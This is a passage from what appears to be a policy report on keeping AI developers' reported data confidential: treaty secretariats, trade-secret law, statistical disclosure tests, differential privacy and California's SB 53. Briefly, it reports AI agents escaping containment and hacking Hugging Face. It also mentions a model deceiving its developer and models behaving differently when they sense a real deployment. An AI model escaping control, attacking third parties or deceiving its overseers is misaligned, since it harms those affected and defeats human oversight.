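If the United States has to pay for a leak, it can sanction those responsible. OPCW employees who leaked, and foreign companies that knowingly helped them, face at least ten years of sanctions. A foreign government that helped faces at least five, unless the president waives them. But most of these provisions apply only when the leak began with OPCW staff or American officials. They do not clearly cover a member state that lawfully receives the file and passes it to its own companies, which may be the more likely danger.

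### In European hands

If Company B offers its model in Europe, the EU may hold a second copy of much of the file. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand technical documentation for such models, including the computing power and time used to train them.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets, source code and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it when it is no longer needed.

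The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings, and it does not override duties to provide information under criminal law. It also keeps the exceptions in EU trade-secret law, which protect journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission and EU governments may share confidential data with regulators in non-EU countries if an agreement with those countries guarantees adequate confidentiality. An international secretariat is not a foreign regulator, so the EU would probably need a treaty or a new law before sending it Company B's file.

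### In the secretariat's hands

Once the file reaches the secretariat, its protection depends mainly on the treaty. Under the OPCW's confidentiality annex, staff may not pass what they learn about a member to any outside state, organisation or person. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance. If necessary, the secretariat must make an inspection report less sensitive before sending it to anyone except the inspected state.

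*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2013) explains that a state must consent to nuclear inspections, usually by signing its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA; joining the agency is not enough. The standard text from the early 1970s obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". A state can also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters. A model protocol from 1997 lets states protect commercially sensitive information by restricting inspectors' access, and requires the agency to have procedures for dealing with breaches of confidentiality. All these promises are between the agency and the state, and the company that runs the plant is not a party to them.

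International bodies usually have immunity from national courts as well. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, which the IAEA's agreement largely follows, makes the organisation's archives inviolable wherever they are, so police may not search them and a court cannot order the organisation to produce them. If a competitor sued Company B over a patent, it could not force the secretariat to hand over the file, though it could still ask the court to order Company B to produce its own copy. Officials have immunity for what they say and do in their work, which makes it harder for a government to pressure an inspector by threatening prosecution.

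This immunity does not stop hackers, and it may not cover copies that the secretariat gives to members. The chemical treaty obliges members to respect the confidentiality level of what they receive and to explain, on request, how they handle it. Penalties for leaking depend on national law. Tanzman and Kellman's 2000 comparison of such laws found that an official could get up to ten years in prison in South Africa and up to two in Britain. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect trade secrets in general. They also specifically protect the test data that companies submit to get medicines and farm chemicals approved, but they have no similar clause for AI records.

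### After a breach

If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention alleges a breach of confidentiality, or there are sufficient indications of one, the director-general must promptly investigate. Members must cooperate, but only "to the extent possible". The best-known investigation followed the 2019 leak of an internal assessment of the suspected chemical attack at Douma. In February 2020, the investigators concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality.

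The director-general has to discipline staff who break the rules and may waive their immunity if the breach is serious. Even after a waiver, prosecution requires a country with a suitable law, jurisdiction over the case, and custody of the suspect. The American penalty of five years in prison also applies to OPCW staff, but Tanzman and Kellman point out that countries can impose penalties on them only if their immunity is waived. If the leaker was working for their own government and has gone home, that government is unlikely to hand them over.

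A victim will find it even harder to get money from the OPCW, because under the annex the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. If a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, the case goes to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each region. They do not represent their governments. In its first report, from 1997, the commission asked for an outside registry to handle its paperwork because it feared that using the OPCW's legal office would look like a conflict of interest when the OPCW was a party to the dispute. The Permanent Court of Arbitration took on the job in 1998.

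The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) set out how a case would run. (The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* document list includes a newer version from 2022.) The accused party has 30 days to answer a claim, and the chair then has up to 21 days to offer mediation. The mediator must meet the parties within 15 days after they accept a plan for the talks. These limits add up to 66 days, plus the time needed to draw up and consider the plan. By then a competitor could have changed its launch date or its prices.

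If mediation fails, the commission can hold a hearing, or the parties can agree to conciliation. The commission then reports on whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it did, but it can only recommend a remedy. A panel can decide the case only if both sides have agreed to arbitration. The parties pay the costs.

According to the OPCW, a dispute between two member states reaches the commission only if both states agree to take it there or the full conference of members refers it. If State B had leaked Company B's file, State B could therefore refuse to take part unless the conference referred the dispute.

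The commission appears never to have decided a dispute. In May 2016, the OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. It ran a simulated case in 2018, according to the OPCW (2018). It was still practising in May 2024, when the organisation's deputy head described it as well equipped to act "if called upon" (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) mentions the commission's 27th meeting but no dispute. The commission meets in private, but its annual reports must cover the kinds and outcomes of disputes it has considered, so a case would probably be on record.

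Serious leaks may have been rare, victims may not have known about them, or their governments may have preferred a quiet complaint to a procedure that usually ends in a recommendation. Whichever is true, nobody knows how well the commission would handle a real case.

### The company without a claim

Company B could not start any of these proceedings, because only member states, the director-general or the conference can bring a case. The commission can choose whether to hear a third party that has "a substantial interest" in the matter. Company B would need to persuade the US government to complain, and the government might care more about preserving the agreement.

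The immunity that keeps a competitor's lawyers out of the secretariat's archive also works against Company B. The company could not sue the secretariat or force it to produce the access log showing who had opened the file. Without that log, Company B might struggle to prove its case even against its own government.

The UN's convention requires the organisation to provide some way to settle private claims, but this has not guaranteed victims a hearing. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. In 2016, an American appeals court ruled that the UN was still immune from their lawsuit.

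States have more power than developers because they can bring complaints and, as a last resort, stop supplying data. Iran, for example, suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after the bombing of its nuclear sites. The risk of losing a state's data gives a secretariat a strong reason to guard governments' secrets. A company cannot make the same threat if its home country's law requires it to report.

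### What could fill the gap

An international body can accept liability and still function. The EU's treaties oblige it to compensate for damage its institutions cause, and companies and individuals can sue it in its own courts. In 1985, the European Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to compensate Stanley Adams for half his losses. Adams had secretly told the Commission about anti-competitive practices at the drug company where he worked, and the company identified him from documents the Commission handed over.

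An AI body could offer companies arbitration, which would keep its archive closed to national courts. The secretariat would sign a contract with each company that reports data, agreeing to take any dispute to independent arbitrators. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has had rules for cases between international organisations and private parties since 1996. The arbitrators could examine the access log under a duty of secrecy and tell the company only what it needed to know.

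The secretariat would also need money to pay an award. Members or large developers could contribute to a compensation fund, much as oil importers do for tanker spills. Suppose each of ten developers would lose $200 million if competitors saw its file, and each file has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. The average yearly loss is then:

10 × $200 million × 0.02 = $40 million

But a single intruder could copy all ten files at once, so the fund would need access to $2 billion or would have to cap its payments. It could pay if a leaked record matched the one in the store, without requiring proof of who leaked it. This would remove the hardest part of a claim, but a company might then also collect for a leak by its own employee.

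Compensation cannot make leaked information secret again, so keeping sensitive details out of the store would often be better. A right to withhold them could follow the practice in nuclear inspections of examining some documents on site. Company B would report the size and dates of its run but keep its code and activity logs on its own premises, where inspectors could read them if a dispute arose. The right would need a limit like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets states protect sensitive material only if they still meet their obligation to demonstrate compliance.

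Deletion dates would reduce what a thief could steal later. A fixed date would be easier to check than the AI Act's rule, which leaves authorities to judge when they no longer need the data. For example, the rules could require the secretariat to delete the details of a run after five years, unless they were evidence in an open dispute. But the secretariat could then not re-examine the run if signs of cheating emerged in the sixth year.

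Someone outside the secretariat would have to check that it had deleted the files, including backups. The OPCW's director-general reports to members every year on how staff handle confidential information, but this is the organisation assessing itself. An independent auditor could compare the access logs with each employee's duties and tell a contributor directly about any suspicious access. The treaty could also require the secretariat to tell affected contributors about a break-in within days. The UN, by contrast, kept the 2019 intrusion into its Geneva and Vienna offices secret. An audit of the secretariat would not show what members did with the data they had received, so members would need to accept audits too.

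### Would the file still be a trade secret?

Reporting a trade secret to an international body should not in itself end the secret's legal protection. Under both American and EU law, a trade secret must have value because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner can meet both conditions while sharing the secret with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. But an owner who voluntarily tells someone without such a duty loses the protection, as Tanzman and Kellman warn.

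The chemical company Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency confidential data about its pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had received under an explicit legal promise of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after a 1978 law made clear that the agency could disclose it. An AI developer would therefore want a legal promise of confidentiality before reporting anything.

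Voluntary reports are riskier than compulsory ones. Under the Uppsala proposal for a Global AI Monitoring Network, companies would volunteer telemetry from their data centres. A company that does this should first get a written secrecy agreement from everyone who will receive the data.

Another possible problem is that OPCW staff have an open-ended duty of secrecy under the treaty, but their secrecy agreements last only five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions only the five years when it describes the ban on disclosure. A competitor's lawyer could use the difference to argue that a company had not protected its older secrets properly. An AI treaty could avoid this by making both duties last as long as the information remains secret.

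A court might also question whether Company B's file was still secret if more than 1,000 people could open it, even if every reader had promised to keep it secret. Iran complained that that many people could open the IAEA's reports.

After a leak, Company B could still sue the leaker and any competitor that used the file and knew or should have known that the disclosure was unlawful. But if the information became generally known, it would no longer be a trade secret, and other companies could use it freely.

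## Does publishing totals, or publishing late, protect the contributors?

Some of the pooled data will have to be published, because outside researchers will want to know how fast the world's compute is growing and voters will want some sign that the agreement is working. The secretariat could publish totals instead of separate records, or wait to publish records until they are old. But totals can still reveal a single contributor's data, a problem national statistical offices have long faced with business data. If a region has only one mining company, for example, the regional turnover figure for mining is that company's turnover.

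### Testing a total before it goes out

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the tests that statistical offices most often apply. In the formulas, X is the total, and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the contributions from largest to smallest.

| Test | The office withholds the total if |
|---|---|
| Minimum number | it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three |
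| Dominance rule | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X |
| p-percent rule | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ |

A published total usually needs at least three contributors because, with only two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. But a minimum number of contributors is not enough to protect them all. If one company accounts for 99 per cent of a region's mining turnover and 50 tiny firms share the rest, the total has 51 contributors but still reveals the big company's turnover to within about 1 per cent.

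Under the dominance rule, a statistical office withholds a total if its n largest contributors make up more than k per cent of it. The p-percent rule is based on how accurately the second-largest contributor, which is in the best position to guess, could estimate the largest contribution. It can subtract its own figure, x₂, from the total, X, to get an upper limit for the largest contribution. This limit is too high by the sum of the remaining contributions. If that sum is less than p per cent of the largest contribution, the estimate is too accurate and the office withholds the total.

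Hundepool and colleagues recommend the p-percent rule. A dominance rule based only on the largest contributor can allow an obviously unsafe total. Suppose a total of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The largest contribution is only half the total, well below a typical limit of 90 per cent, but the second-largest contributor can subtract its own figure and learn that the largest is at most 51,000, which is within 2 per cent of the truth. A dominance rule based on the two largest contributors would block this total, but it also blocks some totals that would be safe.

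### Five developers in two countries

Suppose only five developers train large models. Alder has 40 units of compute, Birch has 25 and Cedar has 20, all in Country 1. Dogwood has 10 units and Elm has 5, both in Country 2. The secretariat requires at least three contributors and sets p at 10.

| Total | Contributors | Second-largest contributor's best guess at the largest | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
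| World: 100 | 5 | 100 − 25 = 75, for Alder's 40 | 87.5% | Passes |
| Country 1: 85 | 3 | 85 − 25 = 60, for Alder's 40 | 50% | Passes |
| Country 2: 15 | 2 | 15 − 5 = 10, for Dogwood's 10 | 0% | Fails |

Country 2's total fails both tests, because Dogwood and Elm can each work out the other's figure exactly.

Country 1's total passes, but the secretariat cannot publish it next to the world total, because anyone could subtract 85 from 100 and get the 15 that the secretariat meant to hide. This is called differencing. To prevent it, statistical offices withhold a second figure that would have been safe to publish by itself. That leaves only the world total when there are two countries, but with ten, the secretariat could withhold one other country's total and publish the remaining eight.

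Readers can often narrow down the hidden figures even then. Hundepool and colleagues give an example for a business table that also works for chips. Suppose one country has 7 units of compute and another has 3, and together they use 6 units for training and 4 for running finished models. The secretariat publishes these four totals but not how each country divides its own chips. The first country cannot be using more than 6 units for training, because that is the total for both countries. It must be using at least 3, because the second country can account for at most 3 of the 6. Statistical offices use software to find such ranges in large tables and check that they are wide enough.

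A secretariat could also publish the ranges themselves. Hundepool and colleagues report that nobody has done this for business tables, partly because statisticians believe most users prefer actual figures. Governments checking a treaty limit might accept ranges more readily, since a range wholly below the limit is enough to show compliance. Another option is to add random noise to the figures.

Whether a total passes also depends on how strict a rule the secretariat chooses. According to *Producing Safe Tables*, a guide to the software that many offices use, it is "not uncommon" to withhold a total if the three largest contributors make up more than 70 per cent of it. In the example they make up 85 per cent, so under that rule the secretariat could not publish even the world total. An industry with so few large companies will fail many tests designed for less concentrated industries.

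Hundepool and colleagues consider it essential to keep the value of p or k secret. If Birch knew that p was 10, it could infer from the fact that the world total was published that the smaller developers together had at least a tenth as much as Alder. Birch could then lower its ceiling for Alder from 75 units to 68. An AI body might find this secrecy awkward, because its members would want to check that it treated them all alike. An independent auditor could make that check for them.

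### What rivals can subtract

The example so far assumes that each developer knows only its own figure. Country 1's government probably knows the figures of all three developers on its territory, since it may have collected them for the secretariat. It can subtract their total, 85, from the world total and learn Country 2's total exactly.

Statistical offices add a company's branches together and count them as one contributor before applying the tests. An AI secretariat that wanted to protect states from one another would likewise have to count each country as one contributor. The world total would then have two contributors instead of five and would fail the tests. Real totals would include more countries, which would help, but allies that shared their figures with one another could subtract them all from the total at once.

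Cloud companies can do the same thing. If a company rents chips to Birch, Cedar and Dogwood and knows how much compute each has, it can subtract their combined 55 units from the total of 100. That leaves 45 for Alder and Elm together, so Alder has at most 45, which is only 12.5 per cent above its true figure. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a total.

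A rival may also have good estimates of figures it does not know exactly. Suppose Birch can estimate the compute of Cedar, Dogwood and Elm to within 20 per cent each. Together they have 35 units, so Birch's estimate of their total is off by at most 7. Birch subtracts that estimate and its own 25 units from the world total, and gets a figure for Alder that is also off by at most 7 units:

0.20 × (20 + 10 + 5) = 7, and 7 / 40 = 17.5%

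An extension of the p-percent rule covers this case. If the second-largest contributor can estimate the smaller ones to within q per cent, the office withholds the total if

(q/100) × (X − x₁ − x₂) < (p/100) × x₁

The world total still passes with p at 10, because 7 is more than 4, but fails with p at 20, because 7 is less than 8.

The error reaches 7 units only if Birch's three estimates are all wrong by the full 20 per cent in the same direction. If the errors are independent and every error up to 20 per cent is equally likely, they partly cancel out, and the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 2.6 units, or less than 7 per cent of Alder's compute. Even in the worst case, Birch could place Alder's compute between 33 and 47 units, a proportionally narrower range than most of Epoch AI's public estimates for named developers.

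The secretariat therefore has to guess how much rivals know. As satellite images and financial reports improve their estimates, a total that was safe to publish one year may not be safe the next.

Contributors can agree to take the risk. If Dogwood and Elm both consented, the secretariat could publish Country 2's total. European trade statisticians go further and apply special tests only to companies that have asked for protection, because the usual tests would hide a very large part of the tables. Hundepool and colleagues write that this drew no serious complaints for a long time. It would probably work less well for AI, since a handful of developers with valuable secrets would all ask for protection.

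### Currency reserves and nuclear warheads

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes figures on how much of the world's foreign-exchange reserves is in dollars, euros and other currencies. Each country's figures are sensitive because they could show, for example, that it was moving out of dollars. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only four IMF employees may see a country's data, and the public gets only world totals, a quarter late. Most of the 149 governments and other bodies that report do so voluntarily.

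The IMF used to publish separate totals for advanced and emerging economies. It stopped in 2015, when it first released a list of the countries that reported, as Kwende and Nephew (2025) explain in *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF’s COFER Data*. Although well over a hundred countries contributed, the IMF judged separate totals too risky because readers who knew which countries were in each group might have been able to work out a single country's holdings.

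A change in a total can also reveal a contributor's data. If a country with large reserves starts reporting, the published figures may jump by roughly the amount it holds. IMF staff used to phase such countries into the totals gradually to hide the jump. This protected them, but Kwende and Nephew acknowledge that it could obscure real trends or create false ones.

The IMF planned to begin using a new method in December 2025 that estimates the currencies held by non-reporting countries from averages for similar countries. Unreported holdings were 7.1 per cent of the world's $12.9 trillion in reserves in mid-2025. When one of these countries starts reporting, its real figures replace an estimate, so the total changes less than it would have without the estimate.

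An AI secretariat could likewise fill in estimates for developers that report late. Suppose it publishes a world total of 95 units because Elm has missed the deadline, and later corrects it to 100. Readers can then work out that Elm has 5. If the secretariat had first included an estimate of 6 for Elm, the total would have moved only from 101 to 100. Readers would learn that the estimate was 1 too high, but they couldn't work out Elm's figure unless they also knew the estimate.

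The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. Until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two governments exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bases twice a year. After each exchange, the US State Department published three totals for each side. On 1 September 2022, for example, the United States had 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,549, one below the limit. The State Department also released a fuller breakdown of American forces, but not of Russian ones.

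Each of these warhead totals came from a single country, so it would fail every statistical test. But the two rivals learned nothing new from the totals, because they had already exchanged the details, and the public figures did not reveal where Russia's warheads were. States might accept a similar arrangement for AI, in which everyone can see a country's chip total and only the secretariat knows the sites.

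### How quickly the data go stale

Delay protects a contributor only if the information loses its value to a rival before publication. Some AI monitoring data lose that value much faster than others. Nobody seems to have measured how fast this happens, so the delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Information | What ends its value to a rival | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration error that let an AI agent escape | Everyone affected fixes it | Days to weeks |
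| The end date of a training run | The developer launches the model | Six months to a year |
| A developer's total compute | The developer buys many more chips | One to three years |
| A model's tendency to ignore signs that it is acting in the real world | Retraining, if it works | Impossible to predict |
| The address of a small data centre | The site closes | Decades |

Old totals still help a rival that knows roughly how fast the industry is growing. Suppose Birch learns today that Alder had 40 units a year ago, and believes Alder's compute has since grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. Birch can infer that Alder now has between 72 and 104 units, or 88 give or take about 18 per cent. A year's delay therefore protects Alder about as much as in the earlier example, where Birch had to estimate the compute of the three smallest developers.

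A single training-run date stops being sensitive sooner than a series of dates, which can help a competitor predict the next launch even when the records are two years old. The secretariat could publish old run sizes without dates or names, which would be enough for most research on trends.

A data centre's address hardly goes out of date, because the building and its power connection may last for decades. The secretariat should probably never publish the addresses of small or hidden sites.

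The US Navy had a similar problem with data on Arctic ice. Its submarines use sonar to measure how far the ice above them reaches below the waterline, and climate scientists wanted the measurements. But exact positions and dates would show where a submarine had been, and even an old track could reveal how the Navy operates. The Navy released data with positions rounded to the nearest five minutes of latitude and longitude (about nine kilometres from north to south) and dates rounded to a third of a month.

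The rounded data were still very useful. Using data from 34 cruises between 1975 and 2000, scientists calculated that the average depth of the ice below the waterline fell from 3.42 metres in 1980 to 2.29 metres in 2000. Rounding did little harm because they averaged over stretches of about 50 kilometres, and such averages change little within a few days.

Releasing data with less detail, as the Navy did, is called coarsening. The size of a training run, rounded to the nearest power of ten and dated only by year, would suit someone studying the growth of AI but be useless to an inspector who needed to match the run to a power reading. Rounding a location also protects contributors less on land than in the Arctic, because a province may have only one large data centre.

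### Late figures and early warning

Publishing late protects contributors with little loss to readers when the readers can wait until the data is no longer sensitive. A researcher who wants to know how fast training runs have grown since 2020 can wait another year for the latest figures, by which time most of the run dates will be harmless. Delay cannot work for a warning about an unfixed flaw, because the warning is useful to criminals for as long as it is useful to other developers.

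Published statistics also come out too late to warn anyone about a forbidden training run. The IMF's figures for the end of March come out at the end of June. On that timetable, a 90-day run that began on 1 January would finish around the March count, and the public would learn about it three months later. By then the developer might be preparing to launch the model or already using it internally.

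Delay should therefore apply only to the public version, not to what analysts and members see. The public then cannot know for months whether the secretariat noticed the run and acted on it.

### California's yearly incident summary

California wrote both aggregation and delay into SB 53, its AI safety law signed in September 2025. Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The basic report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described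 on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Nobody can obtain these reports through a public-records request. The office may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may receive redacted copies.

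From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. An incident that just misses one report might not appear for another year, which is tolerable for a public summary but far too slow for a warning.

Removing names may not hide which developer reported an incident. In January 2026, the only developers publicly known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If they were still the only two and the summary listed a single developer-reported incident, whichever developer had not reported it would know that the other had. More developers may have crossed the threshold since then. Reports from the public and voluntary reports about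 smaller models could also make incidents harder to attribute.

The law defines incidents narrowly, which makes the developers in the summary easier to identify. Most of its categories require death, injury, property loss or harm from a catastrophic risk, though one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The first summary could therefore leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. The few incidents serious enough to qualify would probably be in the news, so readers could match them to the entries. With a lower threshold, the summary would cover more incidents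 from more companies, which would inform the public better and make each developer harder to identify.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still has to decide how to sort and use incident information. If several states publish yearly counts, readers could subtract one state's count from another's, which is called differencing. Suppose two states use the same definition and cover the same developers, except that one also covers Elm. If that state's summary lists seven incidents and the other's lists six, the extra incident is Elm's. Before publishing its own incident counts, an international secretariat would need to check them against every such national and state summary.

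## Can adding random noise make published statistics safe?

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change what the public sees. A secretariat would usually meet this limit by adding random noise to each figure before publishing it. Unlike the usual tests for whether a total is safe to publish, differential privacy does not depend on guessing what outsiders already know.

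### What the guarantee means

A way of publishing statistics is differentially private if it would produce any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not the pooled store included a particular developer's data. Someone who reads the result therefore cannot be confident that the developer's data were in the store. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) says that taking part carries roughly the same risk as staying out.

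In symbols, a method M meets the guarantee if, for every such pair of stores D and D′ and every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, which the secretariat chooses. A small ε forces the two probabilities close together. The value e^ε also limits the factor by which a published result can change a rival's odds on a question such as "did this developer contribute?"

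| ε | Largest shift in the odds | A rival who started at 50% could end at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | over 99.99% |

The limit holds even if the rival knows every other contributor's exact figures and subtracts them from the published total. The secretariat can also tell everyone how it generates the noise, whereas statistical offices try to keep the thresholds of their older tests secret. The secretariat still has to see the exact figures.

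### The Laplace mechanism

The standard way to protect a total has four steps:

1. Fix the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one contributor could add to the total.
2. Choose ε.
3. Draw a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2 × b.
4. Add the random number to the total and publish the result.

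To see why this works, suppose the true total is X with a developer's data and X′ without them. The probability density of publishing a figure y is then proportional to e^(−|y−X|/b) and e^(−|y−X′|/b) respectively. The ratio of these densities is at most e^(|X−X′|/b). Since X and X′ differ by at most Δ, and b is Δ/ε, the ratio is at most e^ε.

The five invented developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, use 100 units of compute between them, 40 of which are Alder's. The secretariat cannot set Δ at 40, because anyone who learned the size of the noise could work out Alder's figure. Suppose it instead decides in advance that no developer will have more than 50 units.

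At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 50 and a standard deviation of about 71. The published total would be unusable, because it would miss the true one by more than 35 units half the time and fall below zero about 7 per cent of the time.

At ε = 10, the standard deviation falls to about 7, which is tolerable for a total of 100. But the guarantee now allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 22,000, so it no longer hides whether a large developer is in the data.

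The amount of noise depends on the largest possible contribution, not on the number of contributors. If 500 developers each had up to 50 units and together had 10,000, noise with a standard deviation of 71 would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

### One incident or one developer?

Counts of incidents look much more promising. Suppose developers reported 200 incidents last year. Hiding any one incident requires Δ = 1, so at ε = 1 the noise's standard deviation is only 1.4. A reader who knew about 199 of the incidents could not tell from the count whether there had been another.

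Noise calibrated to hide a single incident does little for a developer that filed 60 of the reports. Privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of incidents, so ε = 1 for one incident becomes ε = 60 for the developer, which is effectively no protection. To hide all 60 reports with ε = 1, the secretariat would need Δ = 60 and noise with a standard deviation of about 85.

The secretariat could instead count at most ten reports from each developer, which would reduce the standard deviation to 14. But if the other developers each filed ten or fewer, the count would be 50 too low before it added noise.

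### What happens every quarter

Each new release uses up more privacy. If the secretariat draws fresh noise each time, the probabilities of the separate results multiply, and so do the factors that limit them. Two releases at ε = 1 allow a shift of e × e, or e². In general,

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Four quarterly figures at ε = 1 therefore add up to ε = 4, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of 55. After five years, the total ε is 20 and the factor is about 485 million.

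A rival could reduce the noise by averaging the published totals. If the developers' compute hardly changed, averaging four quarterly totals would cut the noise's standard deviation from 71 to 35, and averaging twenty would cut it to 16. To keep a whole year within ε = 1, the secretariat would have to publish each quarter at ε = 0.25, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of 283 to a total of 100.

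More refined accounting gives a smaller total privacy loss for a long series of releases, in exchange for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, but the loss still grows with each release. A secretariat using this method would do better to publish once a year.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau ran the most prominent test of differential privacy. Before that, in the 2010 census, it protected people mainly by swapping the records of some similar households between places. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, including some for census blocks with a single resident.

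Bureau researchers and outside colleagues later tried to reconstruct residents' individual records from those tables. Each table rules out some combinations of residents. If one table shows that a block has two women and another shows that its only Asian resident is a man over 65, few combinations may remain. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild each resident's sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages in 38 groups, only one set of records fitted the tables on 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. On those blocks, an attacker could therefore be certain of having reproduced the bureau's internal, swapped records without seeing them.

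The researchers next matched the rebuilt records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, to see whether an attacker could learn a named person's race and ethnicity. The people most at risk were those who were the only person of their sex and age group on their block and who differed in race or ethnicity from most of their neighbours. About 3.4 million such people lived on the fully reconstructed blocks. With accurate lists, the attack gave an answer for 2.4 million of them, and 95 per cent of those answers were right. Random guesses based on the mix of people on the block were right 20 per cent of the time.

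Critics attacked both stages. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. This objection is fair for the bureau's early claims about the whole population, but not for blocks where only one reconstruction fits. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that vulnerable people were still protected because the bureau had built its tables from already protected data. But Abowd and colleagues checked their answers against the original responses, which had not been swapped.

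Other researchers pointed out, correctly, that simple guessing did about as well as the attack for the population as a whole. With the commercial lists of 2010, guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block was correct 46 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the attack. The bureau's widely quoted early figure of 52 million people at risk, which appears in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), is therefore weak evidence by itself. The result for people who differ from their neighbours is much stronger evidence, because that guess almost always fails for them.

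For 2020, the bureau added noise to the counts and then adjusted them so that, for example, no place had a negative population. When Abowd and colleagues ran this system on the 2010 responses, the attack's accuracy for the most exposed people fell to 22 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Even swapping half of all households left accuracy above 76 per cent. Abowd led the bureau's move to differential privacy, so he had a stake in this comparison, but the critics did not offer a swapping scheme that passed the same test.

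The other dispute was about accuracy. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that the system artificially moved people from racially and politically mixed areas to more uniform ones. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) compared the finished system with swapping and found the two about equally accurate. Their errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, but could be relatively large in places with few people.

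Some researchers had asked for the unadjusted noisy counts so that they could allow for the noise in their analyses. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that most analysts lack the training or computing power to do this. Kenny and colleagues found the unadjusted counts too noisy to use directly. An AI secretariat publishing a few totals would have an easier job, since it could print the standard deviation of the noise next to each one. But an industry with five large developers is like the census's smallest places, where noise did the most damage.

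### Weaker promises for companies

A company usually cares more about hiding its size than its existence. The noise that seemed almost worthless at ε = 10 is more useful for hiding size, because its scale of 5 units is exactly what the secretariat would need to hide a change of up to 5 units in any developer's compute at ε = 1. A rival would know that Alder was large but could not easily tell 40 units from 45.

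Birch, for example, could estimate Alder's compute by subtracting its own compute and its estimates for the other three developers from an exact world total, with a typical error of 2.6 units. The noise would raise that error to about 7.5 units, or 19 per cent of Alder's compute. This protection is useful, but it would weaken with repeated releases.

A flat guarantee of 5 units would cover all of Elm's compute but only an eighth of Alder's. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) proposes a guarantee that varies with a company's size. The traditional aim is to protect every company by the same percentage, which would give Alder eight times as many units as Elm. The paper recommends basing protection on the square root of size, which would give Alder about 2.8 times as many. Its researchers tested the idea on confidential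 US employment and wage records, and report that it protects companies better and produces better statistics than equal percentages. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) also lets the guarantee vary by record.

### Studying how people use AI

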